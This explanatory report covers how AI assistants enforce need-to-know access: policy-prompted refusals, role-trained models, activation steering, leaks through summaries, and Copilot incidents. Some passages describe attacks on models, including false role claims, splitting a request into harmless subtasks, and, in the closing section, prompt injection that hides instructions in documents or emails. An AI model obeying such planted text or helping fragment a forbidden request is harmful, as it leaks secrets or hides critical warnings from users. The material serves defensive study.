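DefenseScoop's report includes no error rates for ACME, and the Pentagon did not immediately answer its question about which AI models the pilot would use. Josh Wallin, of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told DefenseScoop that automation could reduce mistakes in both directions but might also produce them faster. He added that most of the information is probably not sensitive enough for a misclassification to be worrying. If so, an average error rate would be a poor measure of safety, because errors on the few documents that could do serious harm would barely affect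 it.

The plan also marks a change of attitude. ARLIS (2024), a research laboratory at the University of Maryland, had promised in a presentation on declassification tools for the Pentagon that technology "will never supplant humans", although it could assist them.

### Giving the model a policy to apply

If every tag is right, a designer could give a language model the access policy along with the user's question and rely on it to refuse when it should. In *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025) tested this on databases. A user asks a question in ordinary language, and the model either writes a database query that answers it or refuses. The researchers created four roles for each database in two standard collections of databases and questions, Spider and BIRD. The roles ranged from one that could see everything to one that could see only a few harmless tables.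 A fixed program worked out the correct decision for every question and role.

The researchers compared three designs. In the one-step design, a single model reads the policy and either answers or refuses. In the two-step design, one model writes the query without seeing the policy, and a second model checks the query against the policy. The third design uses a model that the researchers fine-tuned, or trained further, on examples of correct decisions.

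Two measures describe the results. *Recall* is the share of forbidden requests that the system refuses, so whatever is left is the rate of wrongful release. *Precision* is the share of refusals that are justified. Low precision means that many refusals are wrongful denials, but it doesn't give the rate of wrongful denial, which also depends on how many legitimate requests there were. Some of the results were:

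| Design | Databases | Forbidden requests refused (recall) | Refusals that were justified (precision) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, GPT-4o-mini | Spider | 70.8% | 91.2% |
| Two steps, GPT-4o-mini | Spider | 86.2% | 89.3% |
| One step, GPT-4o-mini | BIRD | 76.2% | 64.9% |
| Two steps, GPT-4o-mini | BIRD | 94.7% | 77.5% |
| Fine-tuned Mistral 7B | Spider | 92.9% | 93.6% |
| Fine-tuned Mistral 7B | BIRD | 80.7% | 56.2% |

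On Spider, the separate check cut wrongful releases from about 29% of forbidden requests to about 14%. The researchers also fine-tuned a model on Spider alone. It did better than the check on Spider but not on BIRD, where nearly half of its refusals were unjustified. An organisation that trains a model on its present databases might see a similar drop in performance when it adds a new one.

Performance also fell as policies got longer. Klisura and colleagues grouped the BIRD policies by length, with averages ranging from about 2,700 characters in the shortest group to about 22,700 in the longest. Between those two groups, the two-step system's F₁ score, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), fell from 0.90 to 0.69, and the fine-tuned model's fell from 0.77 to 0.55. The error rates behind these scores are harder to trust. For the longest policies, the two-step system's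 recall of 97.4% would mean that 2.6% of forbidden requests got through, but the same table lists a leak rate of 33%. The paper's definitions don't explain the discrepancy, so the Spider figures are more reliable.

The models failed in some ways that a conventional access check doesn't. The smaller models sometimes wrote "Access Denied" and then wrote the forbidden query anyway. In large databases, models replaced a column name with a similar one that did not exist, which broke the link between the query and the policy.

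The models in this experiment were old or small even when the paper appeared. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and the others had between 7 and 14 billion parameters. Current leading models would probably follow a long policy more reliably. But this task doesn't need a language model, because a fixed program supplied the answer key and was therefore always right. A model would be useful where no such program can exist, and Klisura and colleagues acknowledge that real organisational rules are often incomplete, overlapping or ambiguous.

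They also ran a smaller test with more complicated rules, using a set of workplace requests called OrgAccess. The model had to choose between full access, partial access and rejection. With two steps, GPT-4o-mini's average F₁ score across the three answers was 0.38 on the easy requests and 0.25 on the hard ones. It did worst at recognising when somebody should get full or partial access, where a refusal withholds something the person should have.

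### Training the policy into the model

In *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations*, Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples of access decisions instead of giving them a written policy. They invented an organisation with 20 roles and used two versions of it, one with a chief executive directly over 19 staff and another with four departments in between. Each training example paired a question with a role and stated whether that role could have the answer. They then tested the models on new questions and rephrased versions of old ones.

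This is closer to judging need, because the model has to infer from examples which questions belong to which job. But no employer had decided the correct matches. For one set of questions, the researchers grouped an existing collection by meaning and assigned the groups to roles. For the other, they had GPT-4.1 mini write questions to suit each role.

The study usefully reports both wrongful releases and wrongful denials. On the regrouped questions, the most accurate system was ModernBERT Large, a small model that labels text rather than writing it. It was right 90.0% of the time, granted 18.9% of the requests it should have refused and refused 4.7% of the legitimate ones. On the synthetic questions, Llama 3.1 8B was the most accurate at 89.3%, but it granted 25.2% of the requests it should have refused and refused 2.0% of the legitimate ones. The 25.2% is an average over several training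 runs and both versions of the organisation, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points. The same method therefore produced some models that were much safer than others, so an organisation would have to test the specific model it meant to use.

Nearly all the systems rejected almost every request from a role outside the organisation. Need-to-know is mainly concerned with colleagues, though, and when requests came from a real role that lacked permission for that question, the best system rejected 82% of them and the worst 22%.

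Users can also lie about their authority. In a further test on Llama 3.2 3B, some requests began with a false claim, such as that the user was authorised to ask as the chief executive. The model resisted 70% of these attempts, and 87% after training on examples of them. A conventional system would ignore such a claim because it takes the user's role from the login.

Almheiri and colleagues did not test what happens when roles change after training. In a roster-based system, an administrator can delete a name and that person's next request fails. When the policy is in a model's parameters, changing it may require retraining the model and then checking that its other decisions are still correct. This work could be needed often, because a person's need to know can end when a task does.

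Permissioned LLMs (PermLLM), another 2025 system, reduces the problem by dividing what the model has learned. Klisura and colleagues and Almheiri and colleagues report that developers fine-tune small sets of parameters on separate *domains*, each a body of records that requires the same credentials. In a design of this kind, an ordinary credential check decides which parameters a user can access. A user without payroll credentials gets a model without the payroll parameters, which has not learned those records and so does not need to withhold them. However, Klisura and colleagues note that the approach can separate finance from healthcare but not the different roles within a finance department.

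### Steering the model from inside

Two systems from 2026 intervene while a language model is producing its answer. The model turns its input into vectors and transforms them layer by layer. These intermediate vectors are called *activations*. When the same question comes with different permissions in the prompt, the activations differ in a regular way. In one of the systems, a group at the University of Science and Technology of China, working with the computer maker Lenovo, used this regularity to control what a model reveals.

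Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, call their method AAAC. They first run sample questions under each permission, such as "finance" or "legal", and average the activations to get an *anchor* for that permission. When a new question arrives, the system measures how far its activation *h* lies from the anchor **c**ₚ of the user's permission *p*. If the distance is small, the model answers normally, and if it is very large, the system refuses. In between, the system changes the activation:

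*h*′ = *h* + α(**c**ₚ − *h*) − β Σⱼ (**c**ⱼ − *h*)

The sum covers every permission *j* that the user lacks. The first adjustment pulls the activation towards what the user may see, the second pushes it away from what they may not see, and α and β set the strength of each.

Zhang and colleagues tested AAAC on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using 11,000 questions about a company with five departments. The violation rate was 0.5% to 0.9%, compared with 1.8% to 3.3% when they only put the policy in the prompt. But they calculated this rate from the restricted terms that appeared in each answer, so an answer that revealed the same fact in other words could count as compliant. There was also little room for improvement, since the rate was only 2.5% to 4.7% with no policy at all. The gap was wider when users pretended to have another role. They got past the policy in the prompt about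 28% to 31% of the time, and past AAAC 8% to 10% of the time.

The main results don't include a rate of wrongful denial. The nearest measure is another language model's rating of how well answers met the user's legitimate request. AAAC matched or slightly beat the written policy on two models, but on the third the score fell from 0.81 to 0.75. The design also interferes with some legitimate questions, because Zhang and colleagues set the lower distance threshold so that about 5% of permitted questions in their calibration data would exceed it.

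Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PERMIT*, set a harder task. They gave the model a record from a hospital system that contained both permitted and restricted facts, and asked it to reveal only the permitted ones. This is the situation of an assistant whose designer filters too late. Their method starts from the finding that permissions change only a small part of the activation. In one model with 3,584 dimensions, 13 directions accounted for 80% of the change. PERMIT projects the activation onto a small set of learned directions *R*, applies a transformation ψₖ for the user's permission level *k*, and adds the difference back:

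*h*′ = *h* + α*R*ᵀ(ψₖ(*Rh*) − *Rh*)

The original model stays as it was, and training adjusts only *R* and the transformations. The table shows how often answers leaked something restricted, and what share of the permitted facts they included:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: leaks | Llama 3.1 8B: permitted facts included | Qwen2.5 7B: leaks | Qwen2.5 7B: permitted facts included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
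| No permission rules | 96.8% | 80.7% | 97.0% | 70.9% |
| Rules in the prompt | 9.0% | 77.5% | 42.2% | 51.8% |
| ControlNet, an earlier steering method | 1.0% | 58.4% | 17.7% | 55.0% |
| PERMIT, better version | 0.0% | 81.0% | 2.5% | 78.2% |

ControlNet had lower leak rates on Llama, but it also left out much of what the user was entitled to see. PERMIT largely avoided this problem, which is the most encouraging result in any of these experiments. The same written rules also produced very different leak rates in two models of similar size, so a policy that works in one model's prompt may fail in another's.

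A leak rate of 0.0% in a test doesn't establish that the true rate is zero. If a system makes no errors in *n* independent tests, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence, so 3,000 answers without a leak would be compatible with one leak in every 1,000. Sun and colleagues offer no formal guarantee, and they recommend adding PERMIT to existing access controls rather than replacing them. A designer can also keep restricted text from reaching the model by checking permissions in a separate database, as Chen, Tackman and colleagues did with patient records in *Integrating Access Control with Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025).

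### From error rates to numbers of errors

Test sets usually contain a much higher proportion of forbidden requests than ordinary work, where most people ask mostly for things they may see. Almheiri and colleagues, for example, designed theirs so that half the requests were forbidden. The expected numbers of wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals therefore differ between tests and ordinary work.

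Suppose staff make 10,000 requests, 200 of which the system should refuse, and it gets 1% of the forbidden requests and 1% of the legitimate ones wrong. It then wrongly grants 2 requests (1% of 200) and wrongly denies 98 (1% of 9,800). It refuses 296 requests in all, and about a third of those refusals are mistakes. Staff who notice this may start treating every refusal as a probable error and look for ways around the system.

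If ModernBERT Large's error rates carried over to a real workplace, the system would make about 38 wrongful releases and 461 wrongful denials, and about three quarters of its refusals would be mistakes. It would still be right on 95% of requests. A program that approved everything would be right on 98%, while releasing all 200 documents it should have withheld. Overall accuracy is therefore nearly useless for comparing access systems unless the two error rates are reported with it.

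Which error matters more depends on how much harm each one does as well as how often it occurs. In the example with 1% error rates, the 2 wrongful releases do more total harm than the 98 wrongful denials only if the average release is more than 49 times as harmful as the average denial. That is plausible when a release could expose a spy's identity, but less plausible for the route of a convoy that will reach port tonight, if the denials include the escort's crew.

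The calculation also assumes that people ask once. A spy can rephrase a refused request and try again, and Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker with unlimited attempts. If each new wording had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that refuses one wording will often refuse a similar one, but a skilled attacker would choose wordings that differ. A fixed rule that compares tags with attributes doesn't have this weakness, because rewording a request changes neither.

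Tagging errors accumulate when an assistant combines many passages. If an answer draws on 20 passages, and each independently has a 1% chance of carrying the wrong tag, the chance that at least one is mistagged is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. In practice, passages from one document often share a tag, so their errors tend to occur together. If the 20 passages came from four documents, with five passages inheriting each document's tag, the chance would fall to about 4%, but a single error would affect a quarter of the material.

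A passage with a missing restriction causes a wrongful release only if no other passage used in the answer carries that restriction. Suppose that U1 asks about the convoy and the passages include one from D2. D2 is for nation A only, but a false tag on the passage adds nation B to its release list. If another passage is correctly tagged for nation A only, the join still keeps the answer from nation B. By contrast, a single passage with a tag that is too strict is enough to restrict the whole answer. Unnecessary restrictions will therefore tend to spread more readily than missing ones as staff and assistants build new documents from old ones.

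### A fair comparison with people

People make mistakes too, and the Inspector General's figures suggest they make many. Someone handling their thousandth document of the week gets tired, may never have read the guidance, and has good reason to pick the safer marking. A model with a 5% error rate might be an improvement.

The existing evidence can't settle whether machines or people make these decisions more accurately. The Inspector General counted missing blocks on unclassified documents. The experiments counted wrong decisions about invented companies, altered posters and databases with made-up roles. The experimenters compared models with other models or with different prompts, and did not give the same requests to human reviewers. A fair comparison would give people and current models the same requests and background information, and would count wrongful releases and wrongful denials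 separately.

It would also need an answer key that comes from neither side. If officials' past decisions serve as the key, as in the work on diplomatic cables, the officials get a perfect score by definition. A panel of experienced reviewers could instead decide each case independently, and how often they disagreed would show how much of the task has a right answer. If two experts disagree about 10% of documents, a claim that a model is 99% accurate on them has no clear meaning.

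Testers need roughly 1,500 forbidden requests to estimate a wrongful-release rate of about 1% to within half a percentage point at 95% confidence. If only 2% of real requests are forbidden, a random sample would have to contain about 76,000 requests to include that many. Testers would do better to collect extra forbidden requests, especially from insiders who have the right clearance but no need to know, and then adjust the results to match the normal mix of requests.

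Most of these tests don't let people ask questions, but an officer who is unsure can phone the requester and ask what the document is for. The test should allow human reviewers to do that, and the model too if the real system would let it ask questions. It should record how long each takes, since an approval that arrives after the convoy has sailed has the same effect as a wrongful denial. It should also include a third group, people using ordinary software that requires a complete tag and fills in the predictable parts. Much of the human error that the Inspector General measured is clerical, and outperforming people at work that a simple form could do for them should not count in a model's favor.

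A model and human officers would not be equally risky even if they had the same error rate. A hundred officers make different mistakes, so a spy who fools one still has to fool the next. If a department uses one model everywhere, wording that gets a request past it in one office will probably work in every office. To measure this difference, testers would have to check whether the same requests repeatedly get past the model, and whether the same requests repeatedly get past different officers.

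## How can a summary reveal what its reader may not see?

Even a perfect access check would control only which documents people can open. An assistant gives them new text, which can reveal restricted facts. The text can paraphrase a document the reader isn't allowed to open, or reach new readers without the restrictions on its sources. It can also combine harmless facts into a sensitive one, or draw on a file the reader could always have opened but would never have found.

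### Paraphrase

Suppose that D1, which both nations may read, describes the two channels through the strait as equally deep. D2, which only nation A may read, contains a report from an agent in the port that someone mined the western channel on Monday night. U2 asks the assistant which channel the convoy should use. If a passage from D2 reaches the language model, it might answer, "The eastern channel is the safer choice."

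That sentence gives U2 the most useful fact in D2 without any of D2's wording or markings. If U2 had received a page of D2 by mistake, the marking at the top would have revealed the error. Here neither U2 nor nation A's security staff would notice the release, so nobody would investigate it or consider whether the agent was now in danger.

Filtering text by permission before the model runs prevents this if the filter works. The filter can fail if it checks the assistant's account instead of U2's, or if it uses a list of permissions that is a day out of date. Giving the model restricted text with an instruction not to reveal it is even riskier, as Sun and colleagues' tests of PERMIT showed.

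A second program could scan each answer before U2 sees it, but a scan for D2's wording would find nothing. A scan that compared meanings might also miss the leak, because the answer gives advice that follows from D2 but doesn't restate it.

Testers can do better by removing D2 from the store and asking the question again. A language model's output is partly random, so they have to ask it many times with D2 and many times without it. If the assistant recommends the eastern channel in 95 of 100 answers with D2 in the store, and in 50 of 100 without it, D2 is influencing what U2 reads. This violates what computer scientists call *noninterference*, the property that what a user sees does not depend on anything the user may not read. The test is too slow to run on every live answer, and testers have to choose which document to remove, but it works however the model words its answers.

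Noninterference is hard to satisfy because even vague answers can violate it. Suppose a chart divides the strait into 1,024 squares and D2 identifies the one square that contains a mine. If the assistant will say whether any given part of the strait is safe, each answer can halve the number of squares left, so ten answers can locate the mine (2¹⁰ = 1,024). A reviewer who read any one of those answers would see only a general remark about part of the strait.

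A summary can also be seen by people other than the person who asked for it. Microsoft's Channel Agent answers questions in a shared channel of Teams, the company's workplace chat service. Microsoft warns that the agent checks only the permissions of the person asking, so it could summarise files that some other members of the channel can't open. It also doesn't support information barriers, which companies use to keep groups of staff apart, much as in the Chinese Wall policy.

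### Summaries that lose their tags

U1 may read both D1 and D2, so an assistant can summarise them for U1 without releasing anything improperly. The risk is that U1 forwards the summary to U2. The summary should carry the join of the two tags, which bars U2, but if the software gives it D1's tag instead, the enforcement point will let U2 open it. If the summary has no tag, the convoy system would by default refuse it to everyone, whereas in many company systems anyone with access to the folder could read it. U1 may well miss the mistake, since people ask for summaries to avoid reading the sources.

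The remedy is for software to work out the output's tag from the tags on its inputs. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from an organisation's emails, documents and chats, does this. Each organisation ranks its tags, which Microsoft calls "sensitivity labels", by priority. When Copilot in Word, PowerPoint or Outlook creates something from several tagged files, the new item takes the highest-priority tag and its protection settings. In an example from Microsoft, a proposal that draws on a Highly Confidential financial analysis and a Confidential brief on competitors becomes Highly Confidential. Microsoft says the purpose is to protect AI-generated content at least as well as its most sensitive source.

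Copilot in Word has worked this way since early 2024, but files that Copilot itself generated, for example from a chat, did not inherit tags automatically until 2026. Microsoft announced in its release notes for 1 July 2026 that these files now take the highest tag in the data Copilot used, as Kusenberg reports in *Copilot Created the Document* (2026). Collab365 Spaces' *Copilot-generated files now inherit sensitivity labels* (2026) gives the same account. If Copilot can't apply a tag, it notifies the user, who should resolve the problem before sharing the file.

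Kusenberg, an IT consultant, used invented documents about a company takeover to test whether Copilot would carry a confidentiality label over to a new file. Copilot had labeled the conversation Highly Confidential, and the Word report Kusenberg then requested had the same label. This was a single test, so it doesn't show how often the label carries over. Copilot's reply also included a statement that the report had kept its label, but Kusenberg points out that a model wrote that statement, so it isn't evidence. Users need to check the label on the file itself.

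Copilot's rule picks one of the source tags, whereas the join can be a tag that none of the sources has. The two rules produce the same tag if an organisation ranks all its tags in a single order from public to highly confidential. They differ when tags restrict different groups. Suppose one source is releasable to nations A and B, and another to A and C. The join would allow release to A alone. A rule that picks the higher-ranked tag would release the summary to B or to C, although each of them may read only one of the two sources. A company with one tag for payroll staff and another for medical staff would face the same problem with a summary of both kinds of file.

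Copilot can inherit a tag only if it can see one. Microsoft lists several places where it can't:

- Messages in a Teams channel do not carry the channel's own tag, so a summary of messages from a Confidential team shows no tag.
- Copilot doesn't recognise the tags that protect Teams meetings and chats.
- The tag on a meeting invitation covers its text but not its date, time or recipients. The answer to "What meetings do I have on Monday?" therefore arrives without a tag.
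- Copilot Chat doesn't recognise tags on data that it reaches through connections to outside systems.

Copilot can turn documents into a spoken summary. According to Windows Forum's *Copilot Audio Overview Inherits Strictest Purview Label When Saved to OneDrive* (2026), when somebody saves the recording to OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage service, it gets the strictest label on any of its source documents. A recording that stays in a Copilot notebook currently has no label.

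Microsoft also lets users replace an inherited tag, or remove it if their organisation doesn't make tags mandatory. This is useful when a summary leaves out everything sensitive, but it raises McLean's question of who may change a tag. An employee who finds that a colleague can't open a summary can easily change the tag and has little reason to check whether the restriction was right.

The software should also work out the tag from everything in the model's input rather than from the sources the answer cites, because the model may fail to cite a passage that influenced the answer. The input can include earlier parts of the conversation. If U1 asks about D2 at nine o'clock and requests a note for U2 in the same conversation at ten, the text about D2 may still be in the input, and the note should be tagged for nation A only.

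### Harmless facts that combine

A summary can be more sensitive than any of its sources, so inheriting their strictest tag doesn't always protect it. Database designers faced this problem long before language models. Suppose a payroll database refuses any query about one person's salary but gives totals for groups of five or more. A user asks for the total pay of all nine people in an office and gets 540,000, then asks for the total without the director and gets 430,000. Both queries are allowed, and subtraction shows that the director earns 110,000. The database could refuse the second query because it overlaps so much with the first, but it would have to keep a record of every user's queries, and two colleagues could still make one query each and combine the answers.

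This is called the *inference problem*. In work on secrecy, the more common term is the *mosaic effect*, which *MosaicLeaks* (2026) describes as small pieces of information revealing more together than separately.

Suppose D3 contains the hour the convoy will sail, which is TOP SECRET and in compartment K. The convoy could leave at any of the 168 hours in the week. U1 and U2 may not read D3, but they may read three other records. A SECRET fuel order shows that the ships finish refuelling at 18:00 on Wednesday and must sail within 24 hours. A public tide table shows that the largest ship can leave only in a two-hour window around each of the two daily high tides, which on Thursday means 03:00 to 05:00 or 15:00 to 17:00. A SECRET roster shows that the only qualified harbour pilot works from 04:00 to noon every day.

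| Record | Possible hours, from this record alone | Possible hours, combined with the rows above |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel order | 24 | 24 |
| Tide table | 28 | 4 |
| Pilot's roster | 56 | 1 |

The convoy must sail between 04:00 and 05:00 on Thursday. If the SECRET records are releasable to both nations, the join of the three tags is SECRET and releasable to both, so the answer is tagged far below the same fact in D3. The permission filter and the inheritance rule both worked. The answer also passes the noninterference test, since removing D3 from the store would not change it.

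The article *Copilot for Microsoft 365* raises the same objection to Copilot's rule, arguing that a combination of files may need a higher classification than any of its sources. In American secrecy law, Executive Order 13526 addresses this problem by letting officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal something that the separate items do not and that itself qualifies for classification. But somebody has to notice what the compilation reveals, and officials can't review every combination in advance, since a store of 10,000 documents contains about 50 million pairs and 167 billion groups of three.

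A patient analyst could always have worked out the sailing time, but an assistant makes it much easier. It can find and connect the three records in response to one question from someone who did not know they existed. The same ability makes an assistant valuable. The 9/11 Commission wanted analysts to connect facts that agencies held separately, and software that could never combine permitted facts into something new would be useless for that work. A designer therefore can't ban all aggregation and has to decide which conclusions a reader may reach.

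*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) sets out the problem formally for several AI *agents*, which are assistants that can carry out a series of steps. There are *d* agents, and each agent *i* holds its own set of data, *Dᵢ*, which overlaps with no other and is harmless by itself. A sensitive fact, *s*\*, appears in none of these sets. An adversary questions the agents in ordinary language and combines the answers with realistic outside knowledge, such as the organisation's structure. The sensitive fact is then something the adversary can calculate:

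*s*\* = *q*(*S*ᴬ)

Here *S*ᴬ is what the adversary has gathered, and *q* is the reasoning that combines it. No model has stored *s*\*, so deleting it from training data would not help. An agent that checked only its own answers would also find nothing to refuse. In the convoy example, one agent might hold the fuel orders and another the rosters.

Experiments suggest that this works in practice. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) describes an attack called Semantic Intent Fragmentation, which splits a request into subtasks that are each harmless but together violate a security policy. The attack succeeded 71% of the time across 14 business scenarios. If each scenario counts once, that is 10 successes out of 14, with a 95% confidence interval of about 42% to 92%. The attack is clearly possible, but this result is weak evidence of how often it would succeed in a particular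 company. In another study that the paper cites, Li (2026) showed that AI agents could link anonymised interviews to specific people by running web searches that were each permitted.

Facts can also leak through an agent's questions. *MosaicLeaks* examines research agents that read a company's private documents and search the public web in the same task. Suppose an agent reading D2 searches for how long it takes to clear mines from a narrow channel, then for the depth of the eastern channel, and then for Thursday's tides. Together, these searches would reveal much more than the first alone, because whoever runs the search engine could infer that someone expects to take ships through the strait on Thursday and believes the other channel is mined.

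The researchers' remedy is to train the agent against an adversary, a second model that sees only the agent's outside searches and tries to infer the private information from them. The agent earns a reward for completing its task, but loses part of it for any search that helps the adversary, given the searches that came before. This trains the agent to avoid both single searches and sequences of searches that reveal private information. The protection depends on how good the adversary is, because the agent isn't penalized for clues that the adversary misses.

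*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* concludes that nobody has solved the problem in general. An organisation can record which sources contributed to an answer, prohibit particular combinations, or track how each result depends on earlier ones. The paper reports that PCAS, a monitor that tracks these dependencies, raised compliance with policies from 48% to 93%. These measures work best when someone has foreseen the dangerous combination. An official could forbid combining fuel orders with pilots' rosters, but only after realising that together they reveal the sailing time. Agents make this harder because they may find new sources during a task, so nobody can list in advance everything they will combine.

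### Files that nobody had looked for

In December 2026, a comedy sketch on TikTok showed an employee named Brenda asking Copilot for help with her goals for the next quarter. Copilot found a file called "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share" and suggested that she plan around losing her job in February. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) quotes Michael Bargury, a security executive who describes many real cases of agents revealing important information to employees who should not have had access to it. Bargury co-founded Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, and he gives no figures.

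Microsoft answers that Copilot shows people only material they already have permission to view. In Brenda's case, that permission would be the mistake. John describes company-wide sites, public links and group memberships that nobody has reviewed for years, and notes that Microsoft calls oversharing one of the most common risks in adopting Copilot. *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP* (Bertram, 2026) gives a typical example, in which an analyst can open a library of confidential board papers because somebody gave a project group access three years ago. When the analyst asks about the latest quarter, Copilot summarizes those papers.

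Before assistants, many such mistakes went unnoticed because searching took so much effort. Suppose an employee can open 200,000 files, 20 of them sensitive, and spends 30 seconds on each. Choosing files at random, the employee would open about 9,500 on average before finding a sensitive one, which would take roughly 80 hours. Bargury argues that companies relied on this effort to deter curious staff, and that agents don't get tired or frustrated.

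Keyword search had already made information much easier to find for an employee who thought to search for "restructuring". With an assistant that searches by meaning, the user doesn't have to guess the right word or even be curious. Brenda, for example, asked only about her goals. People can therefore come across information by accident that previously only someone determined to snoop would have found.

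The software applied the recorded permissions correctly, but the reader had no need to know, so whether this counts as a wrongful release depends on which standard is used. The access rule allowed the reader to see the file, and people without a need to know had been kept from it only because it was hard to find. The assistant removed that protection. A more accurate model would make the problem worse because it would be better at finding the file.

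Looking back three and a half years after Copilot's launch, *Microsoft Copilot Implementation To Dos in Late 2026* (Redmond, 2026) calls the lack of guardrails at the time "staggering". *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* (Palmer, 2026) reports a survey of security leaders, which found that two-thirds of organisations had delayed or cancelled their use of Copilot for fear of exposing confidential data. CoreView, which sells tools for managing Microsoft 365, carried out the survey. It measures how worried these leaders are, not how often Copilot exposes confidential data.

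The direct remedy is to correct the permissions, which takes time because somebody has to decide who should keep access to each site. Meanwhile, a company can use a *data loss prevention* policy to stop Copilot from processing files and emails with certain tags. Bertram stresses that such a policy does not change anyone's permissions. The analyst can still open the board papers, but Copilot should not summarise them, so the analyst has to read them directly, as before.

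Microsoft's tag-based policy covers only part of what Copilot can read. Microsoft states that the policy applies to emails sent since 1 January 2025, but not to older ones or to calendar invitations. It also can't check files that users upload directly into a prompt, and it has no tag to match in an untagged file. Microsoft plans a further control that would keep untagged files and emails out of the answers of Copilot Cowork, one of its AI agents, if software has already identified them as sensitive. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) gives January 2027 as the expected date.

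### The Copilot fault of January 2026

Early in 2026 the blocking policy failed even for items with the right tags. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) gives the fullest account of the fault, which Microsoft tracked as CW1226324. Customers reported on 21 January that Copilot Chat was using emails tagged as confidential, although their policies should have prevented it. In an advisory dated 3 February, Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up items from the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders seemed unaffected.

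By 10 February, 20 days after the first reports, Microsoft was rolling out a fix, and it expected to finish by 24 February. Customers who had received the fix told Microsoft that it worked. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros asked whether the fault had always existed or came from a later change, which would determine how long the emails had been exposed. It also observed that confidential messages routinely end up in Sent Items, so testing that folder before release would have been easy.

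In a statement quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, Microsoft said that nobody gained access to information "they weren't already authorized to see". It said the users had written the affected emails themselves. It added that access controls and data protection policies had "remained intact", although Copilot had not behaved as intended.

The claim about access is plausible because people are allowed to read their own drafts and sent messages. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* (2026) presumes that Copilot could also read whole threads, including other people's messages, but the user would normally have received those too. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* (2026), an AI-generated incident database entry that is not an official OECD view,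 states that the fault led to privacy breaches. None of these accounts identifies anyone who read an email they were not allowed to open.

But the policy existed to control what Copilot could process, and Microsoft's defence doesn't help there. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* argues that the question was whether the AI had authority to use the emails, and that it had none. The policies remained intact only in the sense that their settings had not changed, since the software did not enforce them in two folders. The reference monitor failed Anderson's first requirement because the system did not check every access.

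A company may have promised a client that no AI system will process certain correspondence, and the Copilot fault would break that promise even if only the author saw the summary. A summary is also easier than the original email to pass on without the email's restrictions. In February, a new file that Copilot made from a summary would not automatically have inherited the email's tag, because Microsoft did not add that feature until July. The fault therefore weakened one of the protections against a later wrongful release, though it did not necessarily cause one.

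### Titles and citations

A blocking policy that works can still reveal that a document exists. After the fix reached its systems, Microsoft 365 for IT Pros sent a confidential email about a fictitious "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot what it could find about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the contents because they were sensitive. A user who had only heard a rumour about Project Bunny would learn from this reply that internal material about it existed.

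Microsoft documents that a blocked item can still appear in an answer's citations, although Copilot doesn't use its contents. This is weaker than Microsoft's earlier promise that the policy could stop Copilot from "even mentioning" files with specified tags. The title "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share" would have alarmed Brenda even without a summary, and the citation would have led her to a file she had permission to open.

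The inheritance rule doesn't solve this either. If an answer inherits its tag only from files whose contents Copilot used, the title of a blocked file can appear in the answer without the file's restriction. The user could then forward the answer and the title to someone who has no access to the file. Organisations can reduce the risk by giving sensitive files neutral names, but staff would have more trouble telling the files apart.

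Hiding a document's existence also has drawbacks. If U2 asks about something in D3 and the assistant responds as though D3 did not exist, U2 learns nothing secret but also doesn't know there is anything to request. The National Security Agency's material on Nawaf al Hazmi went unused for a similar reason. One compromise is to name an office that can help with the subject, without giving a title or confirming that a document exists. To avoid revealing that D3 exists, the assistant would have to refer U2 to that office whether or not the store contained anything on the subject, and the office would have to handle some requests for documents that do not exist.

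## How can text inside correctly tagged data misdirect the assistant?

The leaks described so far can happen even if every source is honest. But a source can also contain text that somebody wrote to control the assistant, such as an instruction for any AI system that reads it to copy other files somewhere. This is called *prompt injection*, and it works when a language model treats text in its data as an instruction. A correct tag doesn't prevent it, because the tag records who may read a document, not whether the document is true or whether a program should follow instructions in it.

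### An instruction inside D1

Suppose nation B's staff write D1, the shared convoy report, partly from notices that shipping agents send them. One agent works for an adversary and adds a sentence in tiny white type to a notice, asking AI assistants to look up everything else about the strait and post it on the convoy's unclassified notice board, which shipping agents can read. A clerk copies the whole notice into an annex of D1. D1's tag is still correct because the report is still SECRET and releasable to nations A and B.

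U1 then asks the assistant to summarise D1. The assistant runs with U1's permissions, so it can also open D2, nation A's report that the western channel is mined. If the language model follows the planted sentence, it fetches D2 and posts its contents on the notice board. Both reads pass the access check because U1 may read both documents.

Bell-LaPadula's ban on writing down would block the posting, as would information-flow control, which tracks tags as data is combined. But the sentence could instead be an instruction to leave mines out of the assistant's answers. U1 would then get a reassuring summary and might send ships down the western channel. No secrecy rule would apply, because no secret would have moved to a lower level, but U1 would not get the most important fact in the store.

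Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, tested an attack on an assistant that a user had asked to check for urgent emails. A marketing email contained an instruction to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and omit it from the summary. When the attack succeeded, the user saw a summary with no sign that anything was missing.

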